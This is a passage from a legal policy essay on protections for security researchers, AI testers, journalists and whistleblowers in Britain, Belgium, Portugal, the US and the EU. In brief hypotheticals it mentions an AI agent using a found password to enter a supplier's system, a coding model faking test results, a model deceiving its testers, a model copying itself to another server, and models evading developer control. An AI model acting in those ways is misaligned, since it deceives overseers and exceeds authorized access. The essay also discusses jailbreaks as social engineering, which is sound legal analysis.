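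The researcher would also have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability. This rule takes harm minimization so far that it makes her findings less useful. Scanners often infer a flaw from a version number, and the owner may already have fixed it in a way the scanner can't detect. If she isn't allowed to check, she can't tell the owner whether the flaw is real or how serious it is, and owners routinely ask for proof before they act.

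She would have to do the work herself and could not direct anyone else to do it. At security companies, senior staff usually supervise junior colleagues and automated tools.

Finally, she would have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the only body that can award chartered status in the profession. Officials told The Record's sources that about 300 people hold chartered status, or roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 skilled workers in the sector. Fewer would qualify if some of the 300 are foreign nationals. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act." Experts called the requirement "pay to play" and said it could exclude academics, hobbyists, bug bounty hunters and people at small firms, who together report a significant proportion of the flaws disclosed worldwide.

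There is a reasonable case for accreditation. A chartered professional has shown some competence, has given her real name and has a title to lose. She also knows before she starts that she meets at least one of the conditions. But accreditation could count in her favor without being compulsory. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) reports that the CyberUp Campaign has proposed a framework with four pillars, which in earlier versions were the balance of harm and benefit, proportionality, intent and competence. Under such a framework, a certificate or a record of useful reports would be good evidence of competence.

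The government worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover, especially if it let researchers enter the servers that attackers use. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the groups want the change and a government may not announce that a case collapsed. The laws also differ so much that one country's experience doesn't show that every broad defense is safe.

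The concern about criminals does little to justify this combination of limits. If the defense covers only scanning that stops at the first sign of a flaw, a thief gains almost nothing by claiming it, so there is little reason to ask who did the scanning. Accreditation would make more sense as a condition for a wider permission, such as entering an attacker's server.

Some of The Record's sources suspect that the government mainly wants to reduce its own legal risk. They described meetings in which officials acknowledged that the act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency replied that its activities comply with the law, and declined to say how many of its staff have chartered status. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

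### The Belgian and Portuguese conditions

Belgium has protected security researchers since February 2023. It revised the conditions in a law of April 26, 2024, which implements NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025, the day after Jarvis made his promise in London. SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026) reports that the CyberUp Campaign regards Portugal as a model because Portugal used a cybersecurity law to change its criminal law, and Britain could have done the same.

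Belgium and Portugal look at what the researcher did and what she was trying to achieve. Neither country requires her to have a certificate, an employer or a particular nationality.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | No fraudulent intent and no intent to harm | The sole aim is to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them |
| Limits on testing | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it | Only what is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting services or altering data |
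| Reporting | A short notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 hours | Immediately |
| Who receives the report | The organization responsible and the national cybersecurity center | The system's owner, the national cybersecurity center and anyone responsible for personal data involved |
| Data | No fixed date for deletion | Confidential, with deletion within 10 days of the fix |
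| Payment | No separate rule, but a demand for money can be evidence of fraudulent intent | No pursuit of economic gain beyond ordinary professional pay |
| Publication | Only with the national center's agreement | No comparable approval rule, but the data must stay confidential |

Belgium's 2023 rules required researchers to report as soon as possible. The fixed deadlines that replaced this are easier to apply, and they bind the researcher, whereas most deadlines in voluntary disclosure put pressure on the company. They can also be harsh, since an honest researcher who finds a flaw on Friday evening and writes to the company on Sunday has missed the first deadline. But the first notice need only identify the system and describe the suspected flaw in simple terms, so a researcher who knows the rule can easily comply.

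Belgian researchers may verify a flaw before reporting it, which the British plan would forbid. Whether a test is proportionate depends on the flaw. Opening one record may be necessary to show that a database is exposed, but copying the whole database almost never is. The protection doesn't cover tests on the systems of sensitive bodies, such as the police, the military and the intelligence services, unless the researcher first makes a written agreement with them.

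The rule on publication is the most restrictive part of the Belgian law. If a company ignores a report, the researcher can't warn its customers unless the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency, agrees. It is better to give that power to a public agency than to the company, which has an interest in keeping the flaw secret. But the agency may have the same interest when the flaw is in a government system.

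Portugal requires a single aim, which raises the same difficulty as the word "solely" in the American charging policy, since few people do anything for only one reason. The payment rule partly solves this by allowing ordinary professional pay, so a salaried tester is clearly safe. A freelancer who lives on bug bounties can argue that they are her professional pay. A student hoping for her first bounty has a weaker argument, even though the company invited her to apply for it.

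Portugal also excludes flaws that the researcher created. This stops a contractor from planting a bug and then taking credit for finding it. It may cause trouble for some AI research, because one way to show that an attacker could corrupt a model is to add doctored text to its training data. A researcher who does that to a company's live model has arguably created the flaw she reports. She would do better to run the experiment on her own copy.

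The Portuguese exemption rules out some methods, including denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and phishing, password theft and other forms of social engineering, or tricking people. Many jailbreaks look like social engineering, as when a tester tells a chatbot that she is a doctor with a dying patient. The ban is presumably meant to protect people from deception, so a court would have to stretch it to cover lying to a program. But a tester who tricked a company's support staff into resetting a password would clearly lose the exemption.

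Both laws cover only vulnerabilities, which limits their use for AI safety much as it does for the American policy. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a technical product or service that a cyber threat can exploit, so neither law offers much to someone who tests a model for discrimination.

### Tests that an AI agent runs

The British plan would require accredited researchers to carry out tests personally, and The Record reports that it doesn't address whether a test run by an AI agent would count. The requirement is awkward even for ordinary software, because researchers scan the internet by giving a program a list of addresses and reading the results. If all automation were banned, the defense would cover almost nothing.

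It is harder to decide whether an AI agent is a tool or a colleague. A conventional scanner runs the checks its user selected, but an AI agent can notice something odd, write a new test for it and move on to another machine without asking. If the agent legally counts as a tool, the researcher who launched it did the work herself, but if it counts as something more like a junior employee, she directed someone else's work and loses the defense.

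It is more sensible to treat the agent as her tool and hold her responsible for limiting which systems it may touch, what it may copy and when it must stop. A court could check those limits using her instructions and the agent's logs. The reported duty to stop at the first flaw would still be a problem, because an agent can find a weakness and confirm it within seconds, before she has read the first alert. She could program it to halt at once, but she would then lose most of the advantage of using an agent.

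Professional Security (2026) quotes Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7, who says that defenders now need "agentic red-teaming" and automated scanning at machine speed, and that the 1990 act was not written for them. Rapid7 has a commercial interest in such work, but Malik is right that the act fits it badly. Section 1 requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorized. Suppose a client authorizes a researcher to test its network with an AI agent, and the agent uses a password it finds there to enter a supplier's system. If the researcher had no idea this would happen, she probably did not commit the section 1 offense and needs no defense. If she watched it happen and let the agent continue, she may well have committed it.

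Belgium and Portugal don't require anyone to test in person, so using an agent doesn't by itself disqualify a researcher. She would have to show that the agent's actions were proportionate, and if it copied 10,000 records, saying that it decided to do so would be a poor excuse. It's less clear when reporting deadlines start. Suppose the agent logs a flaw at midnight on Friday and she reads the log on Monday. If the flaw counts as discovered when the agent logged it, she has already missed Belgium's 24-hour deadline. Counting from when she reads the log seems fairer, but it would reward people who avoid reading their logs. A cautious researcher would have the agent alert her at once or prepare the short notice for her to send.

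### One student under three laws

Imagine a computer science student with no accreditation who uses a pharmacy chain's chatbot to check an order. She mistypes the order number, and the chatbot gives her a stranger's name and prescription. Wondering whether this was a fluke, she tries one more number and sees another stranger's prescription. She takes a screenshot and stops.

In Britain, the student committed no offense when she mistyped the number, because she didn't know it would lead to someone else's record. She probably did commit one when she typed the second number, because by then she expected to see data she had no permission to see. The reported defense would not help her, because she isn't chartered, a conversation with a chatbot isn't a scan, and she continued after seeing the flaw. A chartered professional who did the same would fail on the last two grounds. Both would have to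 hope that prosecutors saw no public interest in a case. A cautious lawyer might tell the student to report the accident and test nothing further, and the pharmacy might then dismiss the accident as a glitch.

In Belgium she has a good chance of protection. Trying a second time seems proportionate, since one strange answer could have been a random error, but trying a hundred times would not. She must send the pharmacy and the national center a short notice within 24 hours and the full report within 72. She loses the protection if she puts off reporting until after her exams or posts the screenshot online without the center's agreement.

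Portugal would require her to report at once, keep the screenshot confidential and delete it within 10 days of the repair. Her second attempt is riskier there, because the exemption does not cover unlawful processing of personal data, and she deliberately looked up a stranger's medical information. Looking up a friend's order with the friend's permission would have proved the flaw just as well. She should not ask for a reward, but an unexpected thank-you voucher ought to be harmless, because it was not the reason she acted.

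None of these rules would stop the pharmacy from closing her account. Each also applies only in the country that made it, so if the chatbot's data is stored on a server abroad, another country's law may apply as well.

### How an impostor would pass

Someone with bad intentions could pass the British test by earning the credential. That would take a British national willing to help, as well as time and money, which a foreign intelligence service has. It would be easier to borrow a credential by having an accredited consultant put his name to scans that someone else ran. The rule on testing in person would be hard to enforce, because a scan looks much the same in the target's logs whoever started it. The main safeguard against abuse is that the credential would give its holder so little, which is also why few honest researchers would get one just for the defense.

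In Belgium an impostor would be more likely to lie about when he found the flaw, because the reporting deadline runs from discovery and only he knows when that was. Suppose a thief spends three weeks copying a company's files, then notices that its administrators have begun to reset passwords. He sends a notice that he wrote on the first day, claiming that he found the flaw that morning. The company can disprove this if its logs go back far enough and record how much he took, but many companies keep poor logs. Portugal's requirement to report immediately has the same weakness. Its rule on deletion is even harder to enforce, because showing that he erased one copy doesn't prove that he has no others.

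A more careful thief would look at very little, report on time and secretly sell the flaw to someone else. He would treat the company as an honest researcher would, so an investigator could tell them apart only by finding the sale. But his report would still alert the company to the flaw, and once the company repaired it, what he had sold would lose much of its value. Accrediting the wrong person brings no such benefit. The benefit is smaller with AI models, since a company may be unable to repair a jailbreak, and the buyer could keep using it long after the report.

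## Shield laws and the question of who counts as a journalist

Britain's planned defense would require somebody to decide who is a genuine security researcher. American courts have faced the same problem with journalists for more than fifty years, because journalists can claim a protection that most witnesses lack. Most American states have a shield law, which limits when a court can force a journalist to name a source or hand over unpublished material, such as notes and recordings. These laws do not excuse crimes committed to get a story, so prosecutors can charge a reporter with burglary for breaking into an office, however important the story.

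Some people who study AI models receive tips or documents from company employees, and others hold back part of what they find when they publish. Either group might want a shield law's protection if the company went to court to get material they had not published. They would first have to show that they count as journalists.

### *Branzburg* and the lonely pamphleteer

The leading case is *Branzburg v. Hayes*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1972. Paul Branzburg, a reporter in Louisville, Kentucky, had watched two people make hashish and promised not to name them. A grand jury, which investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges, ordered him to identify them. The Court heard his case with those of two journalists who had covered the Black Panthers. It ruled five to four that the First Amendment gave none of the three a right to refuse. Reporters had the same duty as other citizens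 to answer a grand jury's questions about a crime.

One of the Court's reasons was the difficulty of deciding who would qualify. If judges created a privilege for reporters, they would eventually have to define who counted as one. The Court called this "a questionable procedure" because press freedom belongs to "the lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a large publisher. It added that lecturers, pollsters, novelists and academic researchers also inform the public, and that almost any author could claim to depend on confidential sources. A privilege covering all of them would excuse many witnesses from testifying, while a narrower one would exclude people with an equally good claim.

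The Court left Congress and the states free to create their own privileges. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that judges should weigh each reporter's claim on its facts. Many lower courts relied on his opinion to recognize a limited privilege, especially in civil suits. They then had to define who counts as a journalist, a task the majority had hoped to avoid.

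### Employment, intent and function

The simplest definition of a journalist depends on the person's employer. Kentucky's statute protected a person's sources for information published by a newspaper or broadcaster by which he was "engaged or employed, or with which he is connected." Branzburg met that test but still lost, because Kentucky's highest court held that the statute protected the identity of an informant, not of people whom a reporter had personally watched commit a crime. The same distinction could hurt AI testers, because someone who gets a model to write malware has observed the behavior herself and would not be covered by a law that protects only sources.

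A judge can easily check who employs someone, but lists of recognized outlets leave gaps. In *Price v. Time* (2005), a federal appeals court held that Alabama's shield law did not cover *Sports Illustrated* because the statute named newspapers, radio and television but not magazines. The magazine had to rely on a weaker constitutional privilege.

Other courts ask what the person intended when she began gathering the information. In *Von Bulow v. Von Bulow* (1987), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered a claim of journalist's privilege by Andrea Reynolds, a close friend of Claus von Bulow. A jury had acquitted him of trying to murder his wife, and her children were suing him on her behalf. They wanted Reynolds's notes on the trial, the manuscript of her book and investigators' reports she had commissioned on the children's lives. To support her claim, Reynolds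 produced a press card from Polish radio and television and said the *New York Post* had issued her a pass for the trial.

The cards did not persuade the court, which held that a journalist must intend, from the start of her investigation, to share what she finds with the public. Reynolds had said that she ordered the investigators' reports partly for her "own peace of mind." The court reasoned that the privilege exists so that people will not be deterred from gathering news, and that someone who investigates for private reasons will do so without it.

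The Second Circuit did not require a person to work for the press. It cited earlier rulings in favor of a documentary maker and the chief executive of a technical drug journal with 70,000 readers. The journal ruling is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety group that regularly publishes test results.

Another federal appeals court narrowed the intent test in *In re Madden* (1998). Mark Madden recorded commentaries for a telephone hotline run by World Championship Wrestling, and a rival company wanted to know his sources. The court required a claimant to be investigating, gathering news, and intending from the start to publish. Madden failed because his employer's executives supplied his information and his job was to entertain and promote. By the same reasoning, a publicist who announces an AI company's new model is not a journalist, even if she intended to publish from the start.

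Because the intent test depends on a person's purpose, an impostor can prepare evidence for it in advance. The test also excludes some honest people who discover things by accident. Suppose a programmer notices that a coding model is faking its test results, saves the transcripts to fix her own software, and decides a month later to publish them. Those transcripts may be unprotected because she had no plan to publish when she saved them.

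A third approach is to look at what the person does. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had leaked details of an unreleased music device to two websites. It argued that the sites had merely reposted its confidential material and that this was not legitimate journalism. A California appeals court refused to decide what counted as legitimate journalism. It held that the state's shield law protected the sites' operators because they gathered and published news, and their regularly updated sites were similar enough to the periodicals the law covered.

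The New Jersey Supreme Court was less generous in *Too Much Media v. Hale* (2011). Shellee Hale had posted accusations about a software company that had suffered a security breach on a message board. The company sued her for defamation and asked for her sources. The court said that a journalist needs no credentials or employer. But it held that the state's shield law protected only people connected with news media similar to those the law listed, such as newspapers and broadcasters, and that a message board was too different. Hale had planned to start a news site and might have had a better claim if she had published there. AI researchers often post their first findings on forums and social networks, so their position is closer to Hale's than to that of the sites Apple pursued.

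### The PRESS Act and the European rule

Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The latest serious attempt, the PRESS Act, defines a "covered journalist" as someone who regularly gathers, writes, investigates or publishes news or other information of public interest in order to share it with the public. The definition doesn't require an employer, a license or a particular medium. Its main restriction is the word "regularly", which would probably exclude a researcher who publishes one exposé in her career.

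The bill would generally stop federal authorities from forcing journalists to reveal sources and unpublished material, or from getting their records from phone and internet companies. It makes exceptions for information needed to prevent terrorism or imminent violence. It would also leave the government free to investigate designated terrorists and journalists suspected of a crime or of being a foreign power's agent. The exclusion for suspected foreign agents is a sensible precaution against spies who pose as reporters, but it depends on the government's own suspicion.

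The House of Representatives passed the PRESS Act without opposition in January 2024. That December, Senator Tom Cotton blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in the Senate, after Donald Trump told Republicans to kill it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 and has not become law.

In the European Union, Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act has protected confidential sources since August 8, 2025. It forbids governments to make media organizations or their editorial staff identify these sources, and it restricts searches and surveillance to find out who they are. A government can override the protection only if a law allows it, an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case, and the measure is proportionate. A judge or another independent authority must normally approve the measure first.

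The European definition depends more on profession than the American bill does. A media provider is a person or company whose professional activity is to offer news or other programs and publications to the public, and who takes editorial responsibility for them. An amateur who uploads videos would normally not qualify. But Article 4 also covers people who might know a source's identity because of a regular or professional relationship with a media organization. A machine learning expert who regularly checks leaked documents for a newspaper could therefore be protected without being a journalist.

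### Project Veritas and the stolen diary

Courts have the most trouble with people who publish but use methods many journalists reject. Project Veritas, a conservative group, is known for using false identities to record people secretly. In 2020 it paid $40,000 for a diary that Joe Biden's daughter Ashley had left at a house in Florida, but it never published the diary. In November 2021 FBI agents searched the homes of the group's founder, James O'Keefe, and two former colleagues.

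Project Veritas argued that journalists may accept material that somebody else stole, a principle with support in Supreme Court precedent. Prosecutors answered that the group was not practicing journalism in any accepted sense, and they also suspected it of taking part in the theft. The two people who sold the diary pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to move stolen property across state lines. Prosecutors said the pair had gone back for more of Biden's belongings at the group's request.

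In December 2023 Judge Analisa Torres rejected Project Veritas's First Amendment objections and let investigators see roughly 900 documents. She noted that the group could hardly claim to be protecting the identity of sources who had already pleaded guilty in public. Prosecutors closed the investigation in February 2025 without charging the group or its staff.

The prosecutors' first argument was much more dangerous than their second. The American Civil Liberties Union condemned the group's deceptions but worried about the precedent. A rule that disqualified journalists for deception would also exclude reporters who take jobs undercover to expose abuse. It might exclude AI testers too, since many jailbreaks consist of telling a model something untrue. A better question is whether the group helped steal the diary, because a court can answer it from messages and payments and would ask the same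 of *The New York Times*.

None of the three definitions would reliably keep out a determined impostor. He can start an outlet, give himself a job there and announce at the outset that he intends to publish. If he publishes now and then, he is also doing what journalists do.

### Press credentials at the Pentagon

One answer would be to have an official body license journalists and to limit shield laws to those it approves. The traditional objection is that whoever grants the status can withdraw it from critics. A dispute over Pentagon press passes that began in 2025 is a fair test of this objection, although a pass gives access to a building, not permission to publish.

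In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a policy requiring news organizations to pledge not to gather information that officials had not cleared for release. The policy covered unclassified information too, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026). The rules that took effect in October required reporters to sign a document about how they could lose their passes. Portnoy (2026) reported for ABC News that the Pentagon could revoke the pass of anyone "reasonably determined to pose a security or safety risk," and that one possible ground was unauthorized disclosure of sensitive but unclassified information.

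Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, according to *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026). Even Fox News, which has generally supported the administration, gave up its passes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times v. Department of Defense* lists among the replacements Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer who promised to make the administration "proud" of his coverage, and O'Keefe, the founder of Project Veritas. The Defense Department admitted O'Keefe as a reporter four years after federal prosecutors had denied that his group practiced journalism.

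The Pentagon's document was a poor criterion for who counts as a journalist. Signing it greatly restricted reporters whose job was to ask officials about things they had not announced, but barely affected people who planned to repeat official statements. It therefore turned away experienced reporters and let in people who had no intention of asking such questions.

*The New York Times* sued in December 2025, and Judge Paul Friedman ruled for it on March 20, 2026. He found that the policy was meant "to weed out disfavored journalists" and that its standards were too vague for a reporter to know what would make her lose her pass. The Pentagon then issued new restrictions and closed the reporters' workspace, and on April 9 Friedman ruled that it had used "slightly different language to achieve the same unconstitutional result," according to *Federal judge* (2026) by the Reporters Committee,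 a press freedom group that had filed a brief supporting the newspaper.

The Pentagon has had more success in court with a rule that all journalists must have an escort inside the building. Friedman halted it in June, but an appeals court restored it on July 16 while the case continues. According to Singh, the panel thought a rule that applied to everyone was probably not a serious enough penalty to count as retaliation. So an authority that may not expel its critics can still make the status less useful to everyone who holds it.

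In September 2026, Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House grounds over coverage he called "fake news." Six days later, Judge Timothy Kelly, whom Trump had nominated, ordered the White House to restore their access. Earlier rulings had entitled journalists to a hearing before they lost their passes (Associated Press, *Judge orders White House to restore access to news outlets Trump banned*, 2026). In October, Kelly extended his order, finding that the ban probably violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The administration appealed the next day (Katz, *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House*, 2026).

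These disputes largely support the objection to licensing. Officials used their control of passes against critical reporters, even in a country whose constitution gives the press unusually strong protection. Courts restrained them because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by viewpoint and requires it to follow a fair procedure. The Constitution places no such duties on private companies. If an AI company approved outside testers and then dropped one who embarrassed it, she could not bring the claim that *The New York Times* won. To be protected, she would need a promise in her contract, a new law, or an approving body that the company does not control.

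### Did *The New York Times* "hack" ChatGPT?

The same newspaper has been accused of bad faith in its testing of AI. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for training models on its articles without permission. Its evidence included about a hundred examples of a model reproducing long passages of its journalism almost word for word. In many of them, the prompt was the opening of an article and the model supplied the rest.

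In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products." It alleged that this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying.

Crosby's argument about the word is more convincing. OpenAI does not describe the tester entering a forbidden part of a computer or taking another user's data. Typing prompts into a product and breaking its terms is poor evidence of a crime, a view reflected in the Justice Department's charging policy. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts is more substantial, but it concerns how often ordinary users would see copied articles, not whether the tester was honest. Even a rare failure can prove that the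 model memorized the text.

OpenAI also complained that the newspaper had mentioned the copying during earlier negotiations but repeatedly refused to share examples, even though the company had offered to fix the problem. Such a refusal would look bad in a security researcher, but the criticism is weaker when applied to someone preparing a lawsuit. The newspaper was gathering evidence of a past wrong, and a fix might have made that evidence harder to reproduce while leaving the past copying unremedied.

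In April 2025 a judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. He did not have to settle the argument about hacking, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

Being a newspaper gave the *Times* little extra protection for these tests. A person who writes prompts for a lawsuit is not obviously gathering news, so she might fail the intent test even if a newspaper pays her. The rules that protect lawyers' trial preparation would fit her work better than a shield law.

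### A researcher with a leaked model document

Suppose an employee of an AI company sends a researcher at a small nonprofit an internal report showing that a model deceived its testers before release. The researcher checks the report against her own experiments and publishes her findings on the nonprofit's website. The company wants to sue the leaker and asks a court to make the researcher name her source.

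| Definition | Would she qualify? |
|---|---|
| Employment, as in Kentucky's statute | Probably not, unless she publishes with a newspaper or broadcaster |
| Intent, as in *Von Bulow* and *Madden* | Yes, if she planned to publish when she began investigating |
| Function, as in *O'Grady* and *Hale* | Probably in California if the site publishes regularly; less clear in New Jersey, and unlikely there if she used a message board |
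| PRESS Act, if Congress passed it | Only if she regularly gathers or publishes such information, and only against federal compulsion |
| Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act | Only if publishing is a professional activity with editorial responsibility, or she has a regular or professional relationship with a media organization |

Her choices before publication could matter more than the quality of her research. She would have a stronger claim under most of these definitions if she worked with a newspaper. She might fail the intent test if she asked for the report out of curiosity and decided to publish only after reading it, even though the public would learn the same thing.

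Even a successful claim would protect her only from having to identify the source or hand over unpublished material. The company could still sue her for revealing trade secrets, and prosecutors could still charge her if she had broken into its network to get the report. The employee's protection would depend on whistleblower law. A shield law also could not keep her experiments secret if she ran them on the company's servers, because the company would already have the transcripts. It could search its logs for prompts that resembled the leaked report and perhaps work out when she received it.

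An impostor could exploit the broader definitions. A competitor might obtain the report by bribery, post it on a new website that claims to cover AI news, and refuse to say where it came from. A court that looked only at function might protect the site at first, but evidence of the bribe would make the competitor liable under ordinary law. Until then, the competitor would have the right to keep its source's name secret, which is much less dangerous than access to a model that can help make a weapon. Legislators can therefore define journalists more broadly than a company can define who can be trusted with such a model.

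## Whistleblower statutes that replaced good faith with reasonable belief

A shield law may keep a leaker's name out of court, but it does not stop her employer from dismissing her once it learns who she is. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or risk, and let workers who suffer retaliation claim compensation. Britain used to protect only workers who reported in good faith, so a worker with a grudge could lose her claim. It has since dropped that condition. Newer laws in Europe and California rely mainly on a belief test, which protects a worker who has reasonable grounds for her report, even if she bears a grudge.

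### How a grudge could defeat a report in Britain

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a threat to someone's health. The act originally also required good faith for every disclosure except one to a legal adviser, as Personnel Today's *Whistleblowers and their rights* explains. It did not define good faith, so tribunals had to decide whether an honest belief was enough.

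In 2000 Mrs. Street, an administrator at a publicly funded advice center for unemployed people in Derbyshire, wrote to the treasurer of a council that helped fund the center. She accused the center's manager of keeping a secret account, taking foreign trips and making her do other organizations' work in her paid hours. A councillor who investigated called the allegations "clearly unfounded," and the center dismissed her. An employment tribunal found that she reasonably believed the allegations were substantially true and that she met every condition for protection except good faith. It concluded that she had acted out of "personal antagonism" toward the manager, based partly on her failure to cooperate with the people looking into her complaint.

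Street's lawyer argued on appeal that good faith meant only an honest intention. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this in *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2003), reasoning that a person can believe an allegation and still make it to pursue a grudge. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers’ Centre* (2004), but held that a worker lacked good faith only if her predominant motive was ulterior. According to Personnel Today's *Court of Appeal makes motive paramount in whistleblowing cases* (2004), the court accepted that whistleblowers often have mixed motives, but their main motive had to be to put right the wrong.

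The investigation rejected Street's allegations, but the ruling against her did not depend on their being wrong. A nurse who accurately reported a dangerous surgeon could also have lost her claim if a tribunal decided that she mainly wanted revenge for a bad appraisal. British discrimination law already had a better rule, under which someone who complained of discrimination lost protection only if the allegation was both false and made in bad faith.

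The motive test gave employers a reason to shift a hearing from their own conduct to the worker's character. In *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer could accuse a worker of bad faith without telling her beforehand, provided she had a proper chance to answer the accusation. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into the doctor Harold Shipman's murders of more than 200 patients, had recommended in 2004 that Parliament delete the words "in good faith."

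In 2013 the UK Parliament removed the requirement that whistleblowers report in good faith. A tribunal can now reduce a worker's compensation by up to 25% if she reported in bad faith, but it can't reject her claim for that reason. The same reform also required her to reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, because workers had been using the whistleblowing law in disputes over their own contracts.

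The new requirement concerns what the worker believed, not why she acted. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), a director at an estate agency alleged that his employer had misstated its accounts, which reduced the commission of about 100 managers, including him. Although he was mainly worried about his own pay, the Court of Appeal let his claim stand because he also reasonably believed that the matter affected the other managers and was of public interest. Belief and motive are easy to confuse, and the distinction still leads to appeals, including the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026).

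In *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017), a hospital dismissed a cardiologist who had raised concerns about patient safety, and it maintained that his disclosures did not qualify for protection. Employment Law Worldview's *Whose lie is it anyway* explains that under British law the tribunal, not the employer, decides whether disclosures qualify. An employer therefore has no defense if it sincerely but wrongly thinks its critic is lying.

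### Reasonable grounds under the EU directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information was true and concerned a breach of the EU laws the directive covers. The person's motives are irrelevant, according to its preamble. Suppose an engineer reports that her company falsified a safety test, and the spreadsheet she relied on turns out to be an early draft. She is still protected if a sensible colleague would have read it the same way. She would not be protected if she had only repeated a rumor from an online forum.

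The directive covers far more people than most employment laws do. It protects people who report a breach they learned of through work, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, unpaid trainees, job applicants and suppliers' workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. If the employer later harms any of these people, it has to prove that it had another reason.

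Workers can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, but the directive restricts when they can go public. Normally a worker must first report to an authority, either directly or after trying the company, and get no appropriate response within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

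These rules apply the belief test to urgency as well as to the facts. A worker who posts evidence that a model is about to help people make a pathogen may keep her protection even if the company had the problem under control, provided she had good reason to think otherwise. Britain's 1998 act has a similar structure but is stricter about money. A worker who goes beyond her employer and the designated regulators must not do so for personal gain.

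### SB 53 clause by clause

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The companies choose most of those practices themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, describes how government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims. Employees can help because they may know that a published claim is false.

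SB 53 applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to exceed the first threshold, and that only OpenAI was publicly known to exceed both.

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee," meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four kinds of incident:

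- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it causes injury or loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

It isn't clear how many employees that definition includes. LawAI says it could include everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming can't be sure, before she reports it, that the definition covers her.

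A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either that the company has broken SB 53's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

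The reasonable-belief standard is generous, but it covers only a narrow range of dangers. The definition sets a 50-person threshold, and nobody can say with confidence whether a new kind of failure would kill 40 people or 60. A model that helps a criminal attack hospitals falls outside the definition however many patients die, because a person directed it. A model that discriminates against job applicants is also excluded. LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

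Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law makes no provision for reports to journalists or the public, even in an emergency. It forbids companies to make or enforce contracts that block the permitted reports.

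Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter monthly on any investigation and inform officers and directors quarterly, except those accused in the report. An employee can use this channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation. The same section therefore contains two standards. Suppose a covered employee misreads a chart and honestly but carelessly concludes that a model tried to copy itself to another server. She is entitled to use the channel, but if the company identifies and fires her, she may have no claim under SB 53 because her belief was unreasonable. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her, which may not be difficult if few people can use the channel.

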